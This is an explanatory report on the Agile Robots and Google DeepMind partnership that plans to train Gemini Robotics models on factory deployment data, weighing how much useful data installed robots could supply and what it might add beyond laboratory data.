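# Factory deployment data as training input in the Agile Robots and Google DeepMind partnership

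## What did Agile Robots and Google DeepMind agree to do?

Agile Robots is a Munich company that builds robot arms, robot hands and humanoid robots for industry. Google DeepMind, Alphabet's AI research laboratory, develops Gemini Robotics, a family of AI models that control robots. On 24 March 2026 the two announced a research partnership. Agile Robots would build the Gemini Robotics models into its machines, the machines would work in factories, and data from that work would help improve the models.

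In a data loop, a company deploys robots, collects data from their work, trains the model on that data and deploys the new version. The partners call theirs an "AI flywheel". The loop is attractive because robot training data is scarce. Language models learned from text that people had already written for other reasons, but no comparable store of robot movements exists, so a robotics laboratory has to produce much of its training data itself, one recorded task at a time. Robots working on a production line could produce such data as a by-product.

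The partners have given outsiders little basis for judging whether this works. They have published the idea of the loop, but they do not appear to have published a training method, a figure for the amount of data, or any results.

### Agile Robots

Chief executive Zhaopeng Chen founded Agile Robots in 2018. The company employed more than 2,500 people around the time of the announcement, according to The Decoder's *Agile Robots and Google Deepmind team up to bring AI-powered robots*. In *Agile Robots to deploy Google DeepMind foundation models on its humanoid*, Wessling and Demaitre (2026) list its main products as the Agile ONE humanoid, the Agile Hand, the force-sensing FR3 arm, the power- and force-limiting Diana 7 arm, and the Thor series of arms. Chen says the company has installed more than 20,000 "robotics solutions" worldwide but does not define the term.

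Agile Robots has grown quickly since March. In November 2026 the Japanese investor SoftBank led a $500 million funding round that valued the company at $8.5 billion (Stanciuc, 2026, *SoftBank leads $500M round valuing Agile Robots at $8.5B*). By then Agile Robots had opened a humanoid robot factory near Munich and was testing its latest systems with manufacturers, including Audi. It is unclear whether the robots in those tests run Gemini models. The Agile ONE is now in series production, according to *Milliardenbewertung*, a report by the news agency dpa in Ostfriesen-Zeitung.

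Published production figures are hard to reconcile. Stanciuc gives about 2,000 humanoids for 2026. According to TechNode's *Agile Robots plans up to 2,000 research humanoids through Nvidia partnership* (2026), Chen plans to produce 1,000 to 2,000 compact humanoids in 2027, though the two figures may refer to different machines. Either way, humanoids can make up only a small part of the 20,000 installations Chen had already cited in March.

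### The Gemini Robotics models

A Gemini Robotics system normally pairs two models. One is a vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes in camera images, a written or spoken instruction and the current state of the robot's joints, and outputs movements. Carolina Parada, who heads robotics at Google DeepMind, introduced the first Gemini Robotics VLA in March 2025. *Gemini Robotics brings AI into the physical world* (Parada, 2025) describes it as the general-purpose model Gemini 2.0 with physical actions added to its outputs. The hope is that what Gemini has learned from text and images, such as what a mug is and where its handle is, carries over to moving objects.

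The other is an embodied reasoning model (ER model), which also works from images and language but plans the task and leaves the motion to another system. Byrne and Xia (2025), in *Building the Next Generation of Physical Agents with Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5*, explain that their version can carry out a step by calling a VLA or any other function a developer supplies. The second option lets a company with its own control software, such as Agile Robots, use the ER model for planning and keep its existing software for the movements.

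The two models divide the work in a task such as kitting, which means picking the parts for one product from bulk bins and placing them in the order the assembly line needs them. The ER model receives the job and the camera images and breaks the job into steps. It sends the VLA a short instruction, such as to take a bracket from the left-hand bin. The VLA converts that instruction and a continuing stream of images into arm and finger movements. Meanwhile, the ER model checks the video for signs that the step is complete, then sends the next instruction or has the VLA try again. DeepMind used this split in a trial on Mercedes-Benz production lines with a humanoid from another maker, Apptronik. The ER model tracked the overall workflow and the VLA controlled the arms and hands, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026), a report from a Chinese news portal.

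In the checking step, the ER model has to determine when a task is done, which is one of the hardest problems in robotics, according to Google's developer post *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2*. If the model mistakes a dropped bracket for a delivered one, the kit goes out incomplete, and the record of that attempt may enter the training data as a success.

A VLA that works on one robot will not automatically work on another. In robotics, an embodiment is a particular robot body, with its own arms, hands, sensors and ways of moving. DeepMind trained its first VLA mainly on data from ALOHA 2, a two-armed research platform, then showed it controlling a pair of Franka arms, which are common in academic laboratories, and adapted it to Apptronik's Apollo humanoid. The Agile ONE and a Diana 7 arm with a gripper are two more embodiments.

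To adapt a general model to a new robot or task, developers usually begin with demonstrations, which are recorded examples of the task done correctly. A person normally produces them by teleoperation, steering the robot by remote control while a computer logs the images and movements. The developers then train the existing model further on these demonstrations, a step called post-training.

Adapting a model to a new robot now takes surprisingly little data. Parada (2026) reported in *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* that DeepMind can adapt its compact VLA, which runs on the robot's own computer, to an unfamiliar two-armed robot in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples. That figure is for getting a new robot to perform a set of tasks, and a production line requires much more. But if a couple of hundred examples are enough to get started, the value of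 data from thousands of hours in factories presumably lies in handling unusual cases and gaining the last few percentage points of success.

Cost is the other reason to look beyond demonstrations, since each hour of teleoperation takes an hour of a person's time. Deployment data is the record of robots doing paid work at a customer's site, including their failures and any human help they needed. The customer already pays for that work, though storing, sorting and labeling the data still costs money.

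### The wording of the announcement

In the press release, Agile Robots (2026) described a "strategic research partnership" that combines DeepMind's models with its own industrial robots. The partners aim to "improve performance" through "robot deployment, data collection, model training and iteration". This means they deploy robots running the models, record what happens, train the models on those records, then put the new version on the robots and repeat the process.

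Deployment comes first in that list, but a factory has little reason to accept a robot that is not yet good enough, and the data that would make it good enough comes from having it in the factory. An earlier step is needed, most likely post-training on demonstrations at Agile Robots or DeepMind, or trials in which the customer tolerates a slow and clumsy machine. Chen told Wessling and Demaitre about "a series of development and deployment phases" and teams "continuously testing, learning and improving system performance", which is consistent with both.

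The partners will start with "high-value industrial use cases", in manufacturing and other industrial tasks "where reliability and scale are critical". They don't name a more specific industry or a particular task.

Agile Robots then describes a flywheel, a business term for a process that feeds itself. In its version, data from real operations improves the models, and improved models widen what the robots can do, "unlocking broader deployment". More deployment would then yield more data, although the company doesn't state this last step.

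None of these links is guaranteed. A factory robot that repeats the same motion ten thousand times a week produces a lot of data but very little new information. A model can improve on average and still fail too often for a plant manager to want a second robot. In its press release, Agile Robots offers no evidence for either link and predicts that joint training, deployment and testing "will create" the flywheel.

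Agile Robots uses the word "reliable" to describe what customers want ("adaptable, reliable automation") and the kind of task the partners will take on. When it describes what the data will achieve, it uses "performance" and "capabilities" instead. A robot that learns to handle five new parts has gained capabilities, but it may still be unreliable and drop one part in fifty. Higher reliability is a natural reading of "improve performance", and probably an intended one, but the partners have not explicitly committed to it.

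In the press release, Chen cites the 20,000 installations as proof of "intelligent automation at scale". They are evidence that Agile Robots can sell and install machines, but neither partner says in the release that those machines will supply data to DeepMind. The flywheel passage is about robots that the partners train, deploy and test jointly. This suggests that it refers to new installations running Gemini models, and there may be very few of those so far.

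It is also uncertain which robots the partners mean. Wessling and Demaitre mention the humanoid in their headline, and the Agile ONE is a plausible candidate. But Agile Robots mentions only its "hardware" and "other AI robotic solutions" in the press release, which could equally mean a fixed arm at a workbench.

### What the partners left out

The announcement omits most of what an outsider would need to judge the loop. Agile Robots did not give the number of robots, their hours of operation, or the volume or type of data. The type may matter more than the volume. A VLA can learn to move from camera video with joint positions and force readings, but not from a daily count of successes and failures. Such a count would still help the partners decide which problems to work on. The partners also did not say whether the data would go to the VLA, the ER model or both.

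The companies named no customer or site. They set no timetable beyond Chen's phases, which have no dates or stated number. They set no reliability target, such as a success rate or an average time between human interventions, so outsiders will not be able to tell from the announcement whether the partnership has met its aims.

The commercial terms are also private. The announcement does not say who pays whom, who owns the recordings, who owns a model improved by those recordings, or what happens to either if the partnership ends. The only public hint about data terms is Chen's remark to Wessling and Demaitre that operational data is used "within the framework of agreed data governance and security standards". This suggests that some agreement about data exists, but Chen did not say who the parties are or whether they include factory owners.

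The companies also don't say whether the partnership is exclusive, but their other partnerships suggest that it isn't. DeepMind works with other robot makers, including Apptronik and Boston Dynamics, and Agile Robots announced a partnership with the chipmaker Nvidia in October 2026. *GTC in Berlin* (Ciupek, 2026) describes the result, the Agile ONE SN, a humanoid 1.4 metres tall with two five-fingered hands. It builds on Nvidia's robotics platform, Isaac GR00T, and runs on Nvidia's Jetson computers. So at least one Agile Robots humanoid is built on technology from a DeepMind rival, and some of the data that the company's machines collect may improve models that compete with Gemini.

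Press releases commonly omit these points, and companies have good reasons to keep contracts and customers private, but the omissions limit what anyone can conclude. The safest reading is that the two companies agreed to try the loop together, on undisclosed terms.

### Before and after March 2026

The partnership did not start from nothing. The public record of the relationship, set beside DeepMind's model releases, is short:

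- 12 March 2025: DeepMind releases the first Gemini Robotics models. Parada names Agile Robots among the "trusted testers" of the ER model, together with Agility Robots, Boston Dynamics and Enchanted Tools.
- 25 September 2025: Parada (2025), in *Gemini Robotics 1.5 brings AI agents into the physical world*, presents the generation that is still current when the partners make their announcement.
- 24 March 2026: Agile Robots and DeepMind announce the research partnership.
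- 30 July 2026: DeepMind releases Gemini Robotics 2. Parada's post closes with thanks to the teams at Apptronik, Boston Dynamics and Agile Robots "for their support".
- 10 November 2026: Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, announces a new VLA, which DeepMind opens to its robotics partners.

The March 2026 agreement seems mainly to have deepened Agile Robots' involvement. As a tester in 2025, the company had access to the planning model, which it could connect to its own controllers. The 2026 agreement covers the Gemini Robotics "foundation models" in the plural and adds joint training. Access to the VLA matters most for a loop that is supposed to improve how robots move. Even in July, DeepMind offered the VLA only to early-access partners, while any developer could try the ER model. The Next Web's *Google's new AI can now walk a humanoid across the room*, a report on the July release,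 lists Agile Robots, Apptronik and Boston Dynamics as partners, separately from a wider group of more than 100 trusted testers.

The thanks in July are weak evidence of anything more, because "support" could as easily mean loaned robots or engineers' time as data. Parada's examples in that post feature Apptronik's Apollo 2 and several two-armed robots, but not the Agile ONE. DeepMind has released two new generations of its VLA since the agreement, and it is not publicly known whether either was trained on data from Agile Robots machines in factories.

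Chen told Wessling and Demaitre in March to expect updates "on key advancements over time". News coverage up to early December 2026 seems to contain no such updates, whether a joint demonstration, a named customer, or a test result. When Agile Robots announced its new funding in November, Chen was asked about humanoids in general and, according to Stanciuc, named three unsolved problems: battery life, weight distribution, and the quality of real-world training data.

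## How much usable data can Agile Robots' installed machines supply?

Most of the machines in Chen's 20,000 installations probably don't record picks, grip failures and human interventions in a form a VLA could learn from. If they did, Agile Robots would have a large advantage in collecting robot data. In *Agile Robots' Industrial Data Moat*, an investor research note, Sacra argues that having so many machines already in use at customers' sites gives the company a head start, with thousands of chances a day to observe these events on real production lines.

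### What the 20,000 installations are

Accounts of Agile Robots' installed machines use different units. Agile Robots counts "robotics solutions" in its press release. Demaitre (2025), in *Agile Robots launches Agile ONE industrial humanoid*, counts "systems", and The Robot Report has elsewhere called them "robots". A solution could be one arm or much more, since Agile Robots says some past projects transformed entire production lines.

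The total has also grown fast. Franka Robotics, the subsidiary that makes the FR3 arm, put the group's total at over 10,000 when it built its 1,000th FR3. Sacra's *Agile Robots* estimates that the total roughly doubled in the second half of 2025, partly through the iw.hub, a flat transport robot that drives under a trolley or pallet and carries it away. Agile Robots completed its takeover of the iw.hub's maker, the former BMW subsidiary Idealworks, in September 2025. But Idealworks' *Built inside production. Scaling globally* says the company's software coordinates only about 1,700 mobile robots worldwide. Transport robots can therefore explain about a sixth of a rise of 10,000, and the rest seems to have no public explanation.

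The arms have strong force sensing. The Diana 7 has a torque sensor in each of its seven joints and controls force to 0.5 newtons, roughly the weight of a 50-gram object, according to Agile Robots' product flyer *Diana 7* (2026). According to an older brochure, the arm is used in Chinese factories to fit electronic components into phones, tablets and computers. The Thor arms handle payloads of up to 20 kilograms. Robotics & Automation News (2026) reported that a Thor 7 Pro assembled engine cylinder heads at a Japanese trade fair in June 2026 and used force readings to check that each part was in place. Agile Robots says its robots adjust their movements a thousand times a second.

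It is less certain that the installed machines have cameras. The Diana 7 flyer lists neither a camera nor a logging function. Customers can connect vision systems through AgileCore, the company's software platform, but it isn't public how many have done so or whether anyone stores the images. Cameras can be added later. Universal Robots, a rival arm maker, lists a kit in its *Technical Specifications* that consists of a camera, a bracket and a small Nvidia computer with a one-terabyte drive. However, someone has to install such a kit at each station, and the customer has to agree to the recording.

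Many FR3s are not in factories, because Franka Robotics markets the arm largely to academic and corporate research laboratories. Krause Automation, formerly part of thyssenkrupp, specializes in complete production systems, but Agile Robots completed its acquisition of the company only in April 2026. Agile Robots was already citing 20,000 installations in November 2025, so that figure presumably excludes Krause's lines.

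The transport robots have the best-documented network connection. BMW has more than 1,000 iw.hubs, which make 30,000 deliveries a day, according to Idealworks' *Autonomous mobile robots*. Idealworks' software logs each delivery, and a cloud service lets planners watch and replay fleet movements across several sites.

The Agile ONE humanoid comes closest to what a VLA needs. It has cameras, laser scanners, and force and touch sensors in its hands, according to Agile Robots' *The next evolution in Physical AI*. But it launched only in November 2025, with full production still to come (Agile Robots, 2025), so it accounts for almost none of the 20,000 installed machines.

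### What a model needs from each recording

For a robot placing a bracket in a kit, a useful recording would contain:

- the images from each camera throughout the attempt
- the joint positions at each moment
- the forces at the joints or fingertips
- the action, meaning the movement command the robot received at each moment
- the instruction, such as "put the bracket in the left tray"
- the outcome: whether the bracket ended up in the tray, and whether a person had to help

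Without the outcome, developers can't tell which recordings the model should imitate.

Agile Robots' arms are best at measuring forces, but the model card for Google DeepMind's compact VLA, *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), doesn't list forces as a separate input. It does list proprioception, the robot's measurements of its own body, which could include joint torques as well as joint angles. Forces are worth recording anyway, because a camera often can't show whether a connector has clicked into place. AGIBOT, a Shanghai maker of humanoids, included force feedback in the robot dataset it released in 2026.

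All these streams also need timestamps from a shared clock. The tip of a Diana 7 can travel at 2.4 metres a second, so an image stamped a tenth of a second late can show the arm 24 centimetres from where the joint readings put it. A model trained on such pairs would learn to match images with the wrong movements. Agile Robots has advertised for a software engineer to synchronize cameras, force sensors and motion trackers for large-scale data collection, which suggests that its machines don't all do this as standard.

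### Scripted arms, transport robots and arms running Gemini

A scripted arm that inserts the same part every ten seconds completes 5,760 cycles in a 16-hour day, nearly all of them alike. Its program issues the same movement whatever a camera would show, so a model could learn to copy the motion perfectly while ignoring the images. The rare cycles in which a part jams are more informative, but a scripted arm often stops and waits for someone to clear the jam. Some conventional arms use a camera to choose where to grip. Their recordings connect images to movements and could serve as demonstrations of that one task.

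A transport robot records routes, obstacles and deliveries. These records might help a humanoid navigate a plant or help an ER model recognize what is there, although neither partner has proposed using them this way. The iw.hub has no arm, so 30,000 deliveries a day yield no examples of a robot picking up a bracket.

When a Gemini model controls an arm, it chooses each movement from the images and the instruction, and the recording shows what followed. This is called on-policy data because the model's own actions produce it, and it includes the situations that the model's mistakes lead to. For example, if the gripper closes a centimetre too far to the left, the bracket tilts, and the model has to continue from there. A skilled person recording demonstrations would seldom create that situation.

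Scripted arms and transport robots can't produce on-policy data for Gemini, however long they run, because Gemini isn't controlling them. The data loop depends on how many robots run Gemini models at work, which the companies haven't disclosed.

### The cold-start problem

The loop has a cold-start problem because it needs a deployable robot before it has any factory data. DeepMind's own figures show how far from deployable a model can be on a new robot. DeepMind tested its compact VLA on two kinds of robot that were absent from its training data until post-training. With the most training data per task, the model succeeded 53.3% of the time on the SO101, a small low-cost arm, and 75.6% of the time on a robot made by Dexmate. At one attempt every ten seconds, even the better result means about 88 failures an hour. DeepMind's larger models may do better, and Parada presented the November VLA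 as an advance in reliability, but a new task on a new robot is likely to start well below the reliability required on a production line.

One way around the problem is to start with a person controlling the robot, which Agile Robots appears to be doing already. In its advert *Intern (m/f/d) Robot Teaching & VLA Data Engineering*, the company seeks a student to teleoperate a "semi-humanoid" at a customer's production site. The student's recorded demonstrations of picking up workpieces and placing them into a fixture will train a VLA to do the job. These recordings include the customer's real parts, fixtures and lighting, but they are not on-policy because the student chooses the movements. The advert doesn't mention Gemini, so the VLA may be Agile Robots' own.

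Developers can also keep the first batch of demonstrations small. OpenDriveLab's *Introducing AgiBot World Colosseo* describes a cycle in which the team records a few demonstrations, trains a model, runs it on a robot and uses the results to decide what to record next. Operators then spend less time demonstrating what the model can already do.

Once the model can do most of a task, the robot can do production work with a person taking over when it gets stuck. This keeps production going, and the recording captures both the mistake and the correction. Agile Robots is hiring an engineer for teleoperation and data collection whose work includes "shared autonomy", in which software and a person control the robot together. The labor cost depends on how often the robot needs help. If each robot needs one minute of help in every ten, one person can cover at most ten robots, and fewer in practice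 because two will sometimes get stuck at once.

Starting with easy tasks lowers the bar further. Demaitre reports that Agile Robots designed the Agile ONE for initial use in structured industrial settings. The company's own factory is one such setting, and there the company itself pays for a dropped part. *Agile ONE humanoid robot for industrial applications* (Bergmeier, 2026) lists likely early jobs such as carrying material between stations, feeding machines, and packing and sorting. A wheeled base would avoid the difficulty of walking. But a robot doing an easy job soon stops encountering anything new, so the company has to keep moving it to harder ones.

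### Agile Robots' own data collection

Agile Robots was collecting training data before it partnered with DeepMind. At the launch of the Agile ONE, it said its AI model had learned from "one of Europe's largest real-world industrial datasets", but did not give the dataset's size. It combines data from the production floor with simulation, teleoperation recordings and "human data" from what it calls data farms. Chen described the mix to Demaitre as a pyramid, with teleoperation and field data at the base, simulation above it, and videos and images at the top.

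When Agile Robots announced in November 2025 that it would train its models on a new German computing cloud, it said the real industrial data came "from its own manufacturing". It mentioned the 20,000 installations separately, as a source of "experience". An engineer's experience of what goes wrong in car plants is valuable, but a vision-language-action (VLA) model can't train on it.

Agile Robots has since claimed more broadly, in *The next industrial revolution*, that its "Robots Academy" is "continuously logging real industrial task data at growing scale". Some of that data may come from customers' machines, but the company doesn't specify the sites, the robots or the number of hours.

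Agile Robots' job adverts suggest that people still produce much of the data. In its *Robot Operator (m/f/d)* advert, the company asks for staff in Munich who are comfortable repeating the same pick-and-place tasks by teleoperation for long periods. Another advert for teleoperators refers to the company's expanding "global data collection efforts". This doesn't prove that installed machines supply little data, since a company could want both demonstrations and deployment data. But it fits with Chen's remark in November 2026 that the quality of real-world training data remains an unsolved problem.

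Agile Robots uses all of this data to train its own models. Four months before the DeepMind announcement, Chen told Demaitre that "models have to be self-trained". It isn't public whether DeepMind has received any of the data.

### An illustrative estimate

With no published figures, the best available guide is a rough calculation. Every number in it is an assumption. Suppose 100 robots run Gemini models for 16 hours a day, 250 days a year:

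100 robots × 16 hours × 250 days = 400,000 robot-hours a year

Most of those 400,000 hours would show the robot succeeding at something it already does well. If 1% are worth keeping because they contain a failure, a recovery, a person's correction or an unfamiliar part, 4,000 hours remain. Keeping 0.1% would leave 400 hours, and keeping 10% would leave 40,000.

Someone also has to find the right 1% quickly. A robot with three cameras that together record about 7 gigabytes of compressed video an hour would produce some 110 gigabytes a day, filling a one-terabyte drive like the one in Universal Robots' kit in about nine days. Software at the site would probably have to discard most of the video before anyone at DeepMind saw it. That software can easily flag stoppages and human interventions, but it could easily discard video of a part being placed slightly wrong if the robot didn't detect the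 error.

Four thousand hours is not much for a fleet of 100 robots. A teleoperator who works 1,600 hours a year and spends half of them making usable recordings produces 800 hours, so five such people could match the fleet. At AgiBot's dedicated collection center in Shanghai, nearly 100 robots generate 30,000 to 50,000 "data points" a day, according to KrASIA's *Inside Agibot's Shanghai center, robots learn to master tasks in human-like ways*. With ten-second cycles, the imagined factory fleet would keep 5,760 attempts a day. If a data point is one recorded attempt, which is a guess, the center collects five to nine times as much with about the same number of robots.

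A fleet of this size would therefore be a poor way to get more hours of data, and its value would have to come from what those hours contain. A larger fleet would make a stronger case on volume. On the same assumptions, 2,000 robots, about as many humanoids as Agile Robots reportedly planned to build in 2026, would yield 80,000 hours, equal to the work of 100 teleoperators. But the share worth keeping would probably fall as the fleet grew, because a better model makes fewer mistakes and additional robots doing the same job mostly repeat what the first hundred have already recorded.

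## What does factory data contain that laboratory data does not?

The strongest argument for factory data is that it includes faults too rare to turn up in a laboratory and outcomes that the factory already checks as part of production. Real parts, awkward lighting and time pressure also matter, but a laboratory can imitate much of them. The partners have not said which of these they want. Chen told Wessling and Demaitre only that operational data "plays an important role in improving system capabilities over time".

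### DeepMind's laboratory data

The technical report *Gemini Robotics* (March 2025) gives DeepMind's fullest description of its robot data. For the first Gemini Robotics VLA, people teleoperated a fleet of ALOHA 2 robots over 12 months and recorded thousands of hours of expert demonstrations, covering thousands of tasks. DeepMind trained the model on these demonstrations and on web documents, code, images, audio and video, to help it understand instructions and handle unfamiliar situations.

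A laboratory dataset that spreads thousands of hours over thousands of tasks has perhaps an hour of data for each, while a factory dataset would have thousands of hours on a single task.

The tasks were also very different from factory work. DeepMind tested the VLA on 20 tasks from the dataset, including folding trousers, stacking measuring cups and wrapping a wire around headphones. Without further training, it succeeded more than 80% of the time on half of them. It struggled to insert a shoelace, probably the closest of these tasks to fitting a cable or plug on an assembly line.

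Six months later, DeepMind added data from a two-armed Franka robot and from Apptronik's Apollo humanoid. *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025) gives no hours for either, but describes the ALOHA dataset as large, the Franka data as moderate and the humanoid data as scarce. An Agile Robots subsidiary makes Franka arms, so DeepMind was training on data from the group's hardware before the partnership began.

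DeepMind disclosed less about its training data in 2026. Its model card for the compact VLA lists "images, text, and robot sensor and action data". The card for the planning model, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), refers to the datasets behind Gemini 3.5 and "additional datasets representing various embodied reasoning tasks". Neither card specifies whether any of the data came from a factory or a partner.

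### How often a rare fault turns up

Suppose that once in 10,000 cycles, two brackets stick together under a film of oil and come out of the bin as one. A laboratory cell running 1,000 cycles a day would meet this fault about every ten days. A fleet of 200 factory cells running 2,000 cycles a day each would meet it far more often:

200 cells × 2,000 cycles a day ÷ 10,000 = 40 times a day

Both cells in this example complete a cycle about every 29 seconds, but the factory runs for 16 hours a day and the laboratory for 8, which only doubles the factory's exposure. The rest of the 400-fold difference comes from having 200 cells, so DeepMind could narrow the gap by building more cells of its own.

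The same arithmetic for other faults gives:

| The fault occurs once in | One laboratory cell meets it | 200 factory cells meet it |
|---|---|---|
| 25 cycles | 40 times a day | 16,000 times a day |
| 1,000 cycles | once a day | 400 times a day |
| 10,000 cycles | every 10 days | 40 times a day |
| 1,000,000 cycles | every 1,000 days | every 2.5 days |

DeepMind's published factory result belongs in the top row. Apptronik's Apollo 2 succeeded at kitting metal brackets 96% of the time in a trial on working Mercedes-Benz lines in Hungary and Germany, according to 凤凰网. DeepMind did not disclose the number of attempts or the cycle time. A robot with that success rate fails about once in 25 attempts, so a single laboratory cell would give researchers 40 failures a day to work on. A fleet would add little until the model could handle the common problems.

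In a fleet at 96%, the rare faults would also be hard to find among the common ones. Someone would have to identify the stuck brackets, which would account for 40 of some 16,000 failures a day, or one in 400.

The 40 faults a day would not arrive evenly, either. Oil on brackets probably comes from one supplier's bad batch, so the fleet might record no stuck pairs for two weeks and then several hundred in one shift at one plant. Those recordings would be nearly identical, and a model would learn much less from them than from 40 faults a day with different causes.

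Once engineers know about a fault, they can usually reproduce it in the laboratory. For example, someone at DeepMind could oil fifty pairs of brackets and record the robot separating them in an afternoon. The fleet is most useful for revealing faults that nobody anticipated, and one clear recording of such a fault may be enough for engineers to reproduce it. The loop could therefore work with very little factory data in the training set if the factories supplied the problems and the laboratory produced most of the examples.

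### The model's own mistakes

A laboratory also produces on-policy data, including the situations that a model's own mistakes lead to, whenever it lets the model control a robot. To test version 1.5, DeepMind built a benchmark of 230 tasks and ran competing models in turn on the same real robots. It could in principle have trained later models on those runs, though it hasn't said whether it did.

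Factory data contains different mistakes from laboratory data, including errors that affect later attempts. If a factory robot drops a bracket, the bracket may wedge under the kit tray and tilt it. The next ten cycles then start from a tilted tray, and the robot has to cope with its earlier error until someone notices. In a laboratory, a researcher normally picks up a dropped object and resets the table before the next attempt. A laboratory that does this every time will rarely record errors that carry over, although it could reset less often.

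### Real parts and contact forces

Parts on a production line vary in ways that a box of samples doesn't. Two brackets can both meet the engineering drawing even though the positions of their holes differ by a few tenths of a millimetre. As the stamping tool wears, the edges of new brackets grow rougher. The robot's finger pads also wear smooth, and the fixture that holds the part slowly works loose. Data from a laboratory that uses fifty brackets from one batch has none of this drift.

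Drift of a few tenths of a millimetre doesn't matter when a robot picks a bracket out of a bin and drops it in a tray, but it determines whether a pin goes into a hole with a tenth of a millimetre to spare. Drift is therefore a stronger reason to record assembly than kitting, although kitting and similar handling tasks are more likely to be a humanoid's first jobs.

Contact forces matter most in assembly. A force sensor registers rising resistance as a plug goes into a connector, then a sudden drop when the latch snaps. Folding clothes or stacking cups produces fewer such events.

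A robot arm's force sensor works in a laboratory as well as in a factory. DeepMind could buy a connector used in a factory, mount a force-sensing Franka arm on a bench and have it insert the connector a thousand times. A factory would add many kinds of connector, in various states of wear. That helps only if the vision-language-action (VLA) model can use force readings, which DeepMind hasn't confirmed.

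### Light, clutter and time pressure

The first Gemini Robotics VLA performed worse when its surroundings changed. DeepMind scored its progress on each task from 0 to 1, giving credit for partly finished work. *Gemini Robotics* reports an average of 0.88 on familiar scenes, which fell to 0.77 with unfamiliar objects around the scene, 0.75 against a new background and 0.71 under different lighting.

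Factories have plenty of such changes. Afternoon sun can come through a skylight and glare off oily metal, or someone may leave a glove in the parts bin. Training data recorded at that station would include both. But DeepMind has since improved on the 2025 scores, and it can change the lighting and scatter gloves in its own laboratory. Many factory stations are also tidier and more predictable than the kitchens and desks DeepMind has been using.

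Some evidence suggests that the step from laboratory to factory is small. Apptronik's chief executive, Jeff Cardenas, said that performance rose markedly after a few weeks of post-training and fell only slightly when the robot moved to the real Mercedes-Benz line (宋, 2026, *谷歌，上线最强机器人模型*). If a model loses so little in the move, there is less lost performance for factory data to recover.

Cardenas sells the robot, though, and gave no figure for the drop. At these success rates, even a slight drop can matter a great deal. A fall from 98% before the move to 96% after it, for example, would double the failure rate.

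In a factory, success also depends on speed. If a line needs a finished kit every 60 seconds, a robot that drops a bracket twice and finishes after 75 seconds has held up the line, even though a laboratory would usually count the task as completed. Developers could use factory records to identify completed attempts that were too slow and stop the model from imitating them.

Speed is a known weakness. When Parada introduced Gemini Robotics 2 in July 2026, she wrote that the robots "have more to advance in movement speed". In laboratory tests, the November model finished tasks 20% to 30% faster than the earlier baseline, so DeepMind can work on speed without a factory. It can also set a 60-second limit in a laboratory, but factory data would mainly help it choose the right limit for each job.

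### An outcome the production line can check

In a laboratory, someone has to decide whether each attempt worked. For *Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation* (2024), a study of how much training data robots need, testers watched more than 15,000 robot runs and awarded up to three points for each step. That is practical for a research project, but 200 factory cells would produce 400,000 attempts a day, too many for people to score.

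The ER model could use video to do some of this judging. Google reports that ER 2 is 91.3% accurate at finding when a given event happens in a recording, with an average error of 0.96 seconds. Judging success is a different task, so the accuracy figure is only a rough guide. But if the model misjudged success at a similar rate, it would mislabel about 87 of every 1,000 attempts. A robot that succeeds 96% of the time fails 40 times in 1,000, so there would be about twice as many wrong labels as real failures.

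A production line often provides better evidence than a laboratory of whether a robot completed its task correctly. A scale under the kit tray can show that a bracket is missing. If the scale fails to detect this, the worker or machine at the next station will have nothing to fasten. A final test may catch a part that is present but badly fitted. The manufacturer already pays for these checks because it can't ship faulty products. They give a model developer a very large supply of labels at little extra cost, and the labels don't depend on the output of the model being trained.

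A final test may run an hour after the robot handled the part and show only that the product is faulty. Before a model can learn from that result, someone has to trace the product back through serial numbers and timestamps to one particular grasp. The labels also cover only what the manufacturer decided to measure. A robot that scrapes a bracket along the side of the bin on every cycle will still pass the weight check, and a model trained on that label will learn that scraping is acceptable.

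A laboratory can't easily reproduce a whole production line's inspection of dozens of different products, although it can put a scale under a tray. Apart from unexpected faults, this inspection is probably the factory's hardest advantage to copy.

### Variety against repetition

The main objection to factory data is its repetitiveness, because the research on robot data suggests that variety is what counts.

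Researchers at Tsinghua University and two Shanghai institutes tested this directly in the 2024 data scaling study. They collected over 40,000 demonstrations, mainly of two household tasks, pouring water from a bottle into a mug and placing a computer mouse on its pad. They then trained many models, varying the number of places, objects and demonstrations, and tested each model in places or with objects that were not in its training data.

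More repetitions soon stopped helping. In the largest set, the researchers had more than 6,400 demonstrations from 16 places with four objects in each. Performance leveled off at about 800 demonstrations, so the remaining 5,600 or so added almost nothing. More places and objects kept helping throughout the range they tested. When each place had its own object, the results roughly followed a power law:

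1 − S = β × N^α

Here S is the model's score, with a maximum of 1, and N is the number of different place-object pairs. β and α are constants fitted to the results, and α is negative, so the shortfall 1 − S shrinks as N grows. Each doubling of N cuts the shortfall by the same proportion, so the last few points require many more pairs. The researchers had 32 pairs and calculated that the mouse task would need 1,191 to reach a score of 0.99, but they did not test this prediction.

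"Data Scaling Laws in Imitation Learning for Robotic Manipulation" recommends about 50 demonstrations for each pairing of an environment and an object, for tasks about as difficult as those it tested. Models trained on 32 pairings for each of four tasks succeeded between 85% and 92.5% of the time in new places with new objects. Four people collected the data for two of those tasks in one afternoon.

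At one cycle every 29 seconds, a factory robot completes 50 repetitions in 24 minutes. If the same rule held in factories, almost everything the robot recorded after its first half hour would be surplus. Twenty robots spread across twenty plants would produce more useful data than two hundred robots doing one job in one plant, which would count as roughly a single place. That favors a company with as many customers as Agile Robots, provided it spreads its Gemini robots among them. Concentrating the robots at a few large sites is commercially easier, however, because those sites are cheaper to support.

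Google DeepMind may already discard repetitive recordings. The model card for its compact VLA lists deduplication, the removal of identical or nearly identical items, as a step in preparing the training data. DeepMind doesn't specify whether this applies to robot recordings as well as to text and images. If it does, most of a factory's successful cycles might never be used to train the model.

However, the 2024 study tested whether a robot could work in a place it had never seen, whereas a factory robot may stay at one station for years. The tests with both new places and new objects also had only 40 trials per model. That is enough to detect a rise in success rate from 60% to 90%, but far too few to detect a fall in failure rate from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000. Repetition may well help reduce failures that rare.

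The study's demonstrations also differed from factory cycles because people recorded each one deliberately, so the last one from a given place was much like the first. On a production line, the brackets might not stick together until cycle 6,400. The study gives developers good reason to discard the data from the thousands of ordinary cycles before that fault, but the line had to run those cycles for the fault to be recorded.

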